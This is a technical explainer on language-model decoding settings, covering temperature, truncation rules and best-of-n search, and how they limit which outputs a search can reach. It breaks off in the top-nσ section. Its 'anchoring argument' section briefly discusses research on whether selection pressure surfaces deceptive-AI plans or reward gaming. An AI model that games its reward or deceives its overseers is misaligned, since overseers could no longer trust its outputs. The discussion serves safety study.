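# Temperature, top-p and other truncation sampling: how decoding settings decide how far a language model's search reaches into unlikely outputs

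## Sampling from a language model, and why the pool of candidates matters

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure then picks one token, appends it to the text and begins the next step. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such procedures, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "decoding" for whatever turns a model's probabilities into finished output.

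Users and engineers can change several decoding settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. Top-k, top-p and min-p are truncation rules, which set the probability of some tokens to zero at each step and rescale the rest to sum to one. In an ordinary chat, these settings mostly affect how varied the replies are. They matter more when a program searches by drawing many texts for one problem and keeping the best. The program can only keep a text it has drawn, so the settings also determine which answers it can find.

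### From a prompt to a token

The network takes in the tokens of the prompt and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, negative ones included, so they cannot serve as probabilities directly. The softmax function converts them. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

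p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third if it is above 0.91. Temperature is a number that divides every logit just before the softmax.

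The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls such a distribution dense. The support is the set of tokens whose probability is above zero under the sampling rule in use. Without truncation, the support is the whole vocabulary, often about 50,000 tokens.

Nearly all of those tokens would be absurd at any given point in a text. They make up the tail, the many tokens the model gives low probability. Each one is unlikely to be drawn, but together they can have substantial probability. If 40,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.000002, their total is 8 percent, so about one draw in twelve picks one of them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called this the "unreliable tail" and proposed top-p sampling to cut it off.

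The tail is a result of training. At each position in a real text, the network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, infer that a network that can't reliably identify impossible tokens will leave a little probability on all of them. This suits a model that scores existing text, since even a bad text should get some score, but it suits a model that writes text much less well. On their account, truncation tries to recover the smaller set of tokens that could really occur in that context.

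### From tokens to whole texts

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

P(x_1 … x_T) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_T | x_1 … x_{T−1})

Drawing tokens one by one from the unmodified probabilities is therefore the same as drawing a whole text from the distribution that this product defines, as *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) notes. The terms "tail" and "support" also apply to this distribution over texts, which has two consequences.

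The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so any particular long text is extremely improbable. A text of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Search depends on the combined probability of a whole class of texts, such as all correct proofs of a theorem, which can be sizeable even though each member's probability is tiny. A single zero in the product makes the entire text impossible, so a truncation rule that removes a needed token at step 40 also removes every text that continues through that token.

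The distribution over texts also depends on the model's stage of training. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using examples, preferences or reinforcement learning (training on a reward signal). Wang and colleagues describe post-training as a way to close the gap between pretraining, which minimises word-prediction errors, and users' expectation of a system that follows instructions helpfully and safely. A base model's probabilities are a rough estimate of what people write, and post-training deliberately moves the assistant's probabilities away from that estimate.

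### Drawing many and keeping one

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, involves no chance and takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss texts that are more probable overall. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while token B has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a text of probability 0.18, although the path through B has probability 0.36.

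A worse problem for search is that greedy decoding produces the same text from the same prompt every time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. A program that runs it a hundred times gets a hundred copies of one answer, and if that answer is wrong, checking the copies won't find a better one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) lists generating multiple completions among the reasons to sample, even for newer models, which are less prone to the repetitive loops that greedy decoding used to produce.

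Best-of-n is a simple search method that draws n samples and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. The scorer may be a set of software tests, a proof checker or a reward model, which is a network that predicts human ratings. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n as perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

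A related quantity, pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K independent attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and pointed out that it amounts to best-of-K with a perfect judge. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

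Chen and colleagues show three example problems on which one sample from Codex passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By this formula, ten attempts would solve the second problem about 84 percent of the time, and a hundred attempts would solve the third about 39 percent of the time. In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased answer. They therefore draw more samples than they need, 200 per problem, count the correct ones, and compute what share of all possible groups of K samples would contain at least one correct sample.

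By the same formula, drawing more samples raises pass@K when p = 0.005, but an excluded answer has p = 0, so its pass@K is zero for every K.

Search can also select among partial texts. In a tree search, the program samples several candidate next steps (such as lines of a proof), scores the partial results, continues from the promising ones and repeats. If a step is never sampled, the search can't reach any text that continues from it.

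### The anchoring argument

Some researchers think this approach has a safety advantage because sampling acts as an anchor, meaning that it keeps the outputs of search close to what the model would typically produce. They argue that the base model learns its probabilities from human text, and that search samples from those probabilities without changing the model. Since the scorer only discards candidates, any that survive are ones the model could have written without a scorer, so they should resemble something a person could have written.

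The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes training a model on human text, prompting it as a good person who wants to accomplish some task, sampling many plans and keeping the best. With a single sample, the result is about as capable, and about as dangerous, as a random good person. The post urges caution about going much further, because more samples bring up plans that are less likely under the original distribution, such as one from a biologist having the best insight of her life or, even less likely, one from a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

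A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the very best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains its appeal with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is almost certainly safe, while a picker who optimises as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad ones. The text also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Some people would get them from human text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls conditioning, or steering a predictive model towards the outputs one wants, the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities out of such models.

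Others doubt that selection is so gentle. In the comments under Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, a post about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the commenter davidad argued that raters approve of answers that look well reasoned, and that in human text looking well reasoned correlates with being coherent. He claimed that filtering samples keeps that correlation, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the model to break it. Erik Jenner replied that strong enough filtering can also destroy the correlation, and wondered whether filtering only seems safer because people rarely filter hard. He later granted that reinforcement learning looked worse in this respect, but was unsure by how much. The main question is therefore how much selection is applied.

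### A limit on support and a limit on density

"Anchor" can mean a support limit or a density limit. A support limit gives some outputs zero probability, so drawing more samples never produces them. A density limit keeps unlikely outputs unlikely but still possible.

Best-of-n can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n. If a text has probability q, the chance that it appears among n draws is at most n × q, and the scorer can only pick from those draws. An output with a probability of one in a billion therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen by best-of-1,000, however high it scores. The same bound applies to a class of bad outputs, with q as their combined probability. A formula in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) leads to the same conclusion. If all possible outputs are ranked by score from 0 to 1, best-of-n has density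 n·y^(n−1) at rank y, which reaches its maximum, n, at the top.

Researchers usually measure the overall shift by its KL divergence, which is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under the new distribution than under the old one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that for best-of-n this divergence is at most log(n) − (n−1)/n, correcting earlier work that had treated this formula as exact. The bound grows slowly with n. A hundred samples give at most 3.6 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), and OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000.

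This limit is relative to the distribution the program samples from. Raising the temperature flattens that distribution, so a rare text may become more common before selection begins.

A designer can also impose a density limit directly, by penalizing the system for every departure from a reference. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) does this for games, using a search that looks for strong moves but is penalized for straying from a policy learned from human play. A similar penalty is common in reinforcement learning for language models. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), its appeal is that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy stay very unlikely.

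LawrenceC, another commenter under Buck's post, observed that plain sampling without top-p gives every token a probability above zero (rounding errors aside), so enough sampling would eventually produce any output. He called the point pedantic, since nobody will draw the ten trillion samples his example required. Truncation would set some of those probabilities to exactly zero.

Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to a model of humans is a weaker guarantee than staying close to humans. In their smallest example, a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model that imitates the person gives it a tiny probability. The model is an excellent imitation by the measure that training minimises, but the divergence measured from model to person is infinite, because the model sometimes does what the person never does. They expect an ideal imitator to give some probability to many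 such actions in unfamiliar situations, because it can't rule them out, and a capable optimiser can then make them more likely. The human reference is also flawed. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments and buggy code among the things that pretraining teaches a model to imitate.

Truncation gives some tokens zero probability, so it could serve as an anchor. Whether it does depends partly on whether it supplies either kind of limit. It makes some texts impossible, but it excludes tokens one step at a time and by probability alone, so the excluded texts need not be the harmful ones. Rescaling then raises the probability of every token it keeps.

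The second question is whether people keep truncation in place when they need coverage, meaning a pool wide enough to contain a right answer. Any limit on search has a downside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, considers systems that deliberately optimise less at run time, on the intuition that it takes more optimisation to find a way to game the reward than to find the intended behaviour. The report expects a significant loss of performance and doubts that the approach would be cost-effective. Truncation settings are much easier to change than a system's design, since anyone who suspects that a cutoff is excluding correct answers can loosen it by editing one number.

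## How temperature reshapes the odds

Temperature changes how often unlikely tokens appear but leaves every one of them possible. The sampler divides each logit by a number T and then applies the softmax as before:

p_T(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The odds between two tokens are the ratio of their probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels and leaves exp((z_i − z_j) / T), which is the original odds raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the odds don't change.

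Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.90 and another 0.001, so the odds are 900 to 1. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which makes them 30 to 1. Setting T = 0.5 squares them, which makes them 810,000 to 1. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows, the probabilities approach equality.

Temperature changes token probabilities but never removes a token, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability at any finite positive temperature. In practice, a very low temperature can nearly exclude a token. At T = 0.1, the odds in the example are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ to 1.

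A sampler can apply temperature without the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result. The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the chance of finding a system in a particular state at a given temperature, with the state's energy in place of the negative logit.

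Mattei and Loureiro also show that raising the temperature always increases the entropy (a measure of spread) of the distribution at a single step. If one token is clearly the most likely, the distribution that temperature produces at that step is also the closest to the original, in KL divergence, of all distributions with the same entropy.

The odds between two tokens understate how much temperature affects the tail, because the tail contains so many tokens. Suppose one token has probability 0.92 and 40,000 others share the remaining 0.08 equally. The tail's share falls to 0.3 percent at T = 0.8 and rises to 43 percent at T = 1.2. At T = 2 it is 98 percent, although the leading token is still almost 700 times as probable as any other token. Real tails aren't flat, and at many steps the leading token has a wider margin, but a modest change in temperature can still move a lot of probability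 into tokens that are almost all wrong.

### One token at a time, or a whole text

Sampling every token at T = 0.5 does not generally square the odds between whole texts, because the sampler rescales the probabilities separately at each step. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the belief that it does a common misconception.

Tempering a whole text x would mean raising its probability to the power 1/T and dividing by a single constant Z, the sum of the same quantity over all possible texts:

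P_whole(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Z

Per-token sampling raises each conditional probability to the power 1/T and divides by a sum for that step. Write c(s) for that sum when the text so far is s:

c(s) = Σ_v p(v | s)^(1/T)

Multiplying the steps together for a text of L tokens gives

P_token(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / [c(s_1) × c(s_2) × … × c(s_L)]

The numerators are identical. Z is the same for every text, but the product of the c's depends on the steps each text passes through. Below T = 1, c equals 1 where the model is certain of the next token and shrinks as the model becomes less certain. Because the c's are in the denominator, per-token sampling gives more weight than whole-text tempering to texts that pass through steps where the model is uncertain. Above T = 1, the effect reverses.

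In a two-step example, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each of those three texts has probability 0.2. After B, only one continuation is possible, so that text has probability 0.4 and is the most probable of the four.

| Probability of the text that starts with B | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempering each token | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
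| Tempering the whole text | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Lowering the temperature at each token makes the most probable text less likely, because the first step favours A without accounting for how A's probability splits three ways at the next step. Lowering the temperature on the distribution over whole texts makes the most probable text more likely.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that, to sample exactly from the whole-text distribution one token at a time, the sampler would multiply each token's tempered weight by a lookahead factor. To compute this factor, it would raise the probability of every possible completion to the power 1/T and add up the results. In the example at T = 0.5, the tempered weights are 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. Their lookahead factors are 1/3 and 1, so the weights become 0.12 and 0.16, and B becomes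 more likely than A.

Nobody can compute that factor for a real model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token completions alone, so the temperature setting that users see works token by token. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) called the usual method "myopic" and fine-tuned models to approximate the whole-text version, which improved accuracy on a multiple-choice analogy task by 10 percent.

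Because of this mismatch, raising the temperature can also make texts less varied, contrary to common belief. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with a vocabulary of two tokens. The first step is almost a coin flip, with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The slightly likelier token leads to another near coin flip, and the other leads to a step that is 99 percent certain. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 sends more samples down the near-certain branch, which lowers the entropy over whole texts from about 1.08 to 1.05 nats. The drop is small, the model is a toy, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether the effect matters in real language models.

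### Sampling from the sharpened distribution

Because exact whole-text tempering is infeasible, Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches a target distribution through a long series of random changes. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the base model assigns to each version. This uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the unknown constant Z cancels. The sampler repeats the rewriting and the accept-or-reject step ten times before moving on to the next block.

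Researchers tested three small models, without extra training, using a sampler that applies T = 0.25 to whole texts rather than single tokens. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 percent with normal sampling, 69.0 percent with ordinary per-token low temperature and 74.8 percent with their sampler. A copy trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems solved 78.5 percent. On graduate-level science questions, the figures in the same order were 27.8, 35.3, 38.9 and 39.9 percent. Ordinary low temperature supplied about three quarters of the sampler's gain in mathematics and two thirds in science, and the rest required generating nearly nine times as many tokens. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the sampler's rewriting loop with estimates of the lookahead factor and cuts the delay more than tenfold.

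Talwar and colleagues dispute the explanation for these gains. They find that such samplers never reach the target distribution with realistic amounts of computation. The estimates of the lookahead factor depend almost entirely on the single most probable completion that the sampler tried. In a related method that keeps 64 partial texts in parallel, all 64 final texts descended from only six distinct beginnings. A much simpler procedure recovered most of the improvement. It runs several low-temperature samples side by side, and at intervals it keeps and copies the partial texts to which the base model assigns the highest probability.

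Fine-tuning models to match the whole-text distribution directly brought them much closer to the target. It beat ordinary low temperature only when the base model already suited the task reasonably well. The two kinds of tempering are mathematically distinct, but it is still unclear whether the distinction is useful in practice.

Sharpening whole texts can even lower accuracy when a program draws many samples. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined this sharpening with majority voting, in which the program draws several solutions and returns the most common final answer. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 percentage points.

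The two-step example shows how this can happen. Suppose the three texts starting with A all reach the right answer by different routes, and the text starting with B is wrong. At T = 1 the right answer has a total probability of 0.6 and usually wins the vote. Whole-text sharpening at T = 0.5 gives the wrong text 0.57, because it sharpens the probability of each text separately, even though three of them share an answer. Yang and colleagues found that sharpening often raised the total probability of correct solutions but raised that of the strongest wrong answer even more. Pass@K still looks good in such a case, since it measures only whether at least one sample is correct.

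### Why text breaks down when temperature rises

People who want samples to cover more of a model's possible outputs usually raise the temperature, but beyond some point the text becomes nonsense. This happens partly because a higher temperature raises the combined probability of the many unlikely tokens. It also happens because each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next one. After a strange token, the model's predictions are less certain, so another strange token becomes more likely.

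Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, looked for this effect by measuring token-level entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the positions in a text. To save computation, they counted only the 1,000 most probable tokens at each position. As they raised the temperature, entropy rose slowly at first and then sharply, which they call the entropy spike.

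Raising the temperature flattens every distribution, so flattening alone might have caused the spike in entropy. To check, the researchers forced the model to follow the text it had produced by greedy decoding and measured entropy along this fixed text at the same high temperatures. Entropy stayed low, though it should have spiked here too if flattening alone were the cause. The increase therefore comes mostly from the contexts that high-temperature sampling creates. The test doesn't show how a text gets into those contexts or whether it can get out again.

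For that, Du and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of error and recovery. It divides all tokens into proper and improper ones and gives the sampler a starting error rate, the chance of drawing an improper token. If the error rate at some step is e, then it changes as follows, where r is a constant above 1 and e_start is the starting rate:

after an improper token: e becomes 1 − (1 − e)^r

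after a proper token: e becomes e^r, but never less than e_start

With r = 2 and a starting error rate of 0.10, one improper token raises the rate to 0.19, a second in a row to 0.34 and a third to 0.57. A single proper token after the first mistake brings the rate back to 0.10. When errors are rare, the text nearly always recovers, but when they are common, each error tends to lead to more.

In the simulation, temperature changes the starting error rate. There are 10 proper tokens with logits around 0 and 30,000 improper ones with a logit of −10. If the proper tokens' logits are all treated as 0, the starting error rate is about 0.2 percent at T = 0.7, 12 percent at T = 1 and 79 percent at T = 1.5. Over 512 steps, the simulated entropy curve is flat and then rises steeply, much like the measured curves, and the share of improper tokens climbs quickly past the point where the steep rise begins.

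The resemblance is suggestive, but the snowballing is an assumption of the model. Nobody measured e or r in a real network, and the sheer number of improper tokens, 30,000, would produce a sharp rise even without snowballing. The fixed-text test is better evidence that context matters, because it used real models.

### Choosing a temperature for many samples

If quality collapses at the spike, a good temperature for drawing many samples should lie close to it, where the samples are as varied as they can be without losing quality. Du and colleagues used this idea to develop TURN, a method that chooses a temperature without needing questions with known answers. It generates outputs at T = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, averages the token-level entropy at each setting and takes the logarithm. The growth of this curve slows as temperature rises, then starts to speed up at the spike, and TURN picks the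 temperature where this change happens. In a check on one model, about 40 sampled questions were enough for a stable estimate.

The best temperature also depends on how the program uses the samples. Majority voting needs the correct answer to be the most common one, while best-of-n needs only one correct sample and can tolerate more bad ones. Across 13 models on competition mathematics, the middle of the best temperature range averaged 0.68 for voting and 0.78 for best-of-n. The measured difference was 0.092, so TURN adds 0.1 to the temperature for best-of-n and nothing for voting.

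The tests covered 13 models on 200 mathematics problems, using voting, and 13 models on 100 programming problems, using best-of-n with software tests as a perfect scorer. At 128 samples per problem, accuracy at the temperature TURN chose was within two percentage points of the best for 12 of the 13 models in mathematics and 11 of the 13 in programming. The table compares TURN with using one fixed temperature for every model.

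| Average accuracy lost against each model's best temperature | T = 0.1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.9 | T = 1.1 | TURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, majority voting | 8.6% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Programming, best-of-n | 22.5% | 10.7% | 5.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

TURN's advantage over a well-chosen fixed temperature is half a point or less. Without the extra 0.1, TURN loses 1.1 percent in programming, slightly more than a fixed T = 0.9. The more important result, in the left-hand columns, is that very low temperatures hurt best-of-n far more than voting, because the samples are nearly alike.

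The best temperature also rises with the number of samples. In the heatmap for Mistral-7B-Instruct on mathematics, low temperatures worked best when the program drew only a few solutions, and higher ones worked better as the number grew. Higher temperatures add variety but also produce more bad solutions, which matter less when there are many samples. The best range changed little beyond 32 samples.

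The best temperature also depends on how a model was trained. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model worked best at the lowest temperatures, the version trained to follow instructions at higher ones, and the version fine-tuned on mathematics at the highest. More generally, the lower a model's entropy on a task, the higher its best temperature, with correlations of −0.90 in mathematics and −0.78 in programming. Du and colleagues suggest temperatures of 0.9 to 1.1 for models tuned to the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general ones.

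These results come from models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The mathematics runs used top-k with k = 20, so the sampler could never choose a token outside the 20 most probable, whatever the temperature. The programming runs had no such limit, but even with 128 samples and a perfect scorer, most of the models did best at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.1. Searching for one correct answer worked best with more spread than voting did, but without going far into the tail.

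### The positions where a wrong token costs the answer

A single temperature applies equally to every position in the text, although some positions allow much more variety than others. A solution can begin "First, find the price" or "We start with the price" and still be right, but when it states the price, usually only one number is correct.

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Control the Temperature* with a quantity they call sampling risk, the drop in accuracy from drawing one token at random instead of greedily. At a given position, they first let the model finish greedily and check whether the final answer is correct. They then draw the next token at random, let the model finish greedily from there, and check how often the answer is still correct.

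In one of their examples, a pair of football boots originally cost 30 and is on sale at two-thirds of the price. Llama-3.1-8B, the model they used throughout, correctly works out that two-thirds of 30 is 20. When it then starts to state the price, it gives 20 a probability of 0.68 and 30 a probability of 0.32. If the sampler draws 30, the model continues with "30 − 20 = 10" and finishes with a total of 105 instead of the correct 115. At T = 2, the probability of drawing 30 rises to 0.41. A cutoff on unlikely tokens helps little here, because a token with probability 0.32 is far from the tail.

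One study took 100 correct greedy solutions to school-level word problems and examined the positions where the model's first choice was a whole number. Sampling at some of these positions tended to turn a correct solution into a wrong one, and those positions also tended to have high entropy. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a related pattern for whole-text sharpening, which departs from the base model mainly at sparse clusters of high-entropy decision points.

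Troshin and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict the risk from the network's internal activations. Their method, selective sampling, takes the most probable token wherever the classifier predicts high risk and samples at high temperature with min-p everywhere else. They scored each method by the area under a curve of accuracy against variety, measuring variety only among correct answers. Selective sampling scored 0.42 on one set of school problems, compared with 0.38 for min-p alone, and 0.30 on pre-algebra competition problems, compared with 0.25. A simpler version that used only entropy to decide when to switch did worse, so high entropy is only a rough guide to the risk.

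The idea that only a few tokens are critical fits the easier school problems much better than the harder competition problems. At T = 1, the method switched to the most probable token at about 2 percent of positions in the school problems and 37 percent in the competition problems. At T = 3, those shares rose to 17 and 44 percent. The classifier may be overcautious on the competition problems, where its predictions were less accurate.

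The classifier's training data are a more serious limitation for search. They included only problems that greedy decoding had solved, so the classifier could learn where sampling turns a correct solution into a wrong one, but not where it would correct a wrong one. If the model's most likely token at the decisive position is wrong, a rule that always picks that token there would repeat the mistake in every sample.

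## How truncation rules choose which tokens survive

Temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common, but only truncation rules them out. At each step, a truncation rule picks an allowed set A and rescales the probabilities of the tokens in it:

p'(i) = p(i) / Σ_{j in A} p(j) for tokens in A, and 0 for all others

The rules differ in how they pick A.

### Loops and gibberish

In February 2019 OpenAI presented a surprisingly fluent article about unicorns that its model GPT-2 had written. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that the article's quality depended on top-k sampling, the decoding method used. They gave GPT-2 Large a passage about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and continued it with other decoding methods. Beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at once, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the unmodified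 probabilities produced text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor rambling about television reporters.

They then generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step, so predictable text has low perplexity.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
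|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Unmodified sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Human text is far less predictable than the text beam search produces, perhaps because people avoid stating the obvious. Each time a phrase repeats, another repetition becomes more probable, so loops reinforce themselves. Unmodified sampling avoids loops but draws so many unlikely tokens that the text becomes incoherent.

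Top-p also scored highest on a measure that combines human ratings with a statistical comparison to human text, at 0.97 against 0.67 for unmodified sampling. Both truncation rules initially scored nearly zero because they make most tokens impossible, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10 percent of the original distribution back in before scoring. The 0.97 is therefore for a softened version of top-p.

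### Top-k and top-p

Suppose a vocabulary has eight tokens, with probabilities 0.48, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 3 it keeps 0.48, 0.20 and 0.12, which sum to 0.80, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

A fixed k works badly at some steps because the number of words that would fit varies. A small k removes good words when hundreds would fit, and a large k keeps bad ones when only one or two would. Rescaling then makes those bad words more likely than they were before truncation.

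Top-p lets the number vary. It goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches p:

A = the smallest set of most probable tokens with Σ_{i in A} p(i) ≥ p

With p = 0.9, the total is 0.88 after four tokens and 0.94 after five, so top-p keeps five.

Top-p's running total can exclude plausible tokens when one token dominates. It can remove any token with a probability up to 1 − p, which is a high probability for one token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a document beginning with "Donald", and the model assigned "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, top-p then allows only "Trump", which rules out anyone else named Donald. After "My name", it allows only "is" and excludes "was".

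This can also prolong the repetition that top-p was meant to prevent, because once the model assigns nearly all the probability to continuing a loop, top-p removes the tokens that would end it. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47 percent of its top-p continuations, compared with 23 percent under a rule that removed only tokens below a tiny fixed probability. Removing more tokens can help when there is one right answer. After a prompt listing countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while looser rules also allowed wrong continuations.

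### Cutoffs on each token's own probability

Epsilon sampling, the rule with the tiny fixed cutoff in that test, keeps every token whose probability exceeds a floor ε:

A = {i : p(i) > ε}

Hewitt and colleagues tried probability floors, ε, between 0.0001 and 0.001. Such a floor works where one token dominates but removes too many tokens where probability is widely spread. For example, after the single word "The", top-p with GPT-2 allows over ten thousand possible next tokens, and ε would have to be impractically small to allow as many.

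They therefore proposed eta sampling, which lowers the floor as entropy h rises:

A = {i : p(i) > η}, where η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−h))

The factor exp(−h) is the probability each token would have in an even distribution with the same entropy. With ε = 0.0009, √ε is 0.03, so the floor starts to fall once the entropy exceeds that of an even choice among about 33 tokens. If 10,000 tokens were equally likely, each with a probability of 0.0001, epsilon sampling would reject them all, while eta sampling would lower its floor to 0.000003 and keep them all.

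In 294 human comparisons of long GPT-2 Large documents, readers found the ending from eta sampling more plausible 53 percent of the time and the ending from top-p more plausible 40 percent of the time. The two rules scored almost the same on an automatic measure of similarity to human text. At least for GPT-2, the choice between them seems to matter less than whether to truncate at all.

Min-p, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced, sets the floor relative to the most probable token:

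A = {i : p(i) ≥ m × p_max}

Here m is the min-p setting, often 0.05 or 0.1. With m = 0.05, the floor in the eight-token example is 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.024, and six tokens survive. Supporters of min-p recommend it for high temperatures, but other researchers dispute how much it helps.

Min-p with setting m keeps exactly the same tokens as top-p with p = 1 − m if the logits are spread evenly from the maximum down to minus infinity, as Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Top-nσ*. Real logits aren't spread evenly, but in the eight-token example at T = 1, min-p 0.1 and top-p 0.9 both keep five tokens.

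### Rules that can remove the most probable token

Unlike the rules so far, which cut only the least likely tokens, locally typical sampling can also remove the most likely ones. *Locally Typical Sampling* motivates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but seeing it would be surprising because a typical sequence has about 60 heads. By analogy, each word in a typical text should be about as surprising as the average word drawn from the model's distribution at that step, rather than always the most probable one.

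The surprise of a token is −log p(i), and its expected value is the entropy h. The rule ranks tokens by how far their surprise is from h and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total:

rank by |h + log p(i)|, smallest first, and stop when the total reaches p

In the eight-token example, h is 1.53 nats. The token with probability 0.20 ranks first because its surprise, 1.61 nats, is closest to h. The 0.12 token ranks second and the 0.48 token third. With a total of 0.9, the rule keeps the same five tokens as top-p. With a total of 0.3, it keeps only the 0.20 and 0.12 tokens and excludes the most likely token, at 0.48.

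This pushes sampling away from the most probable token, but the effect is this strong only when p, the total probability to be kept, is low. The removed tokens have a combined probability of at most 1 − p, so at p = 0.95 the rule can drop the most probable token only if its probability is at most 0.05. That happens when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

Evidence is mixed on whether locally typical sampling reduces repetition. *Locally Typical Sampling* found that it produced fewer repetitive loops than top-p or top-k in summaries and stories, with competitive quality. But in the test with repeated biographies, GPT-2 Large kept looping in 56 percent of cases under locally typical sampling, more than under top-p. Hewitt and colleagues think this is because they used a stricter setting for locally typical sampling (0.92) than for top-p (0.95).

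### Newer rules that work without a probability cutoff

Tang and colleagues apply their rule, top-nσ, to the logits. They noticed that most logits in a vocabulary form a bell curve, with a few far above it. They first tried to find the useful tokens by their distance above the average, but the right distance varied too much from step to step. Measuring down from the largest logit, M, worked better:

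A = {i : z_i > M − n × σ}

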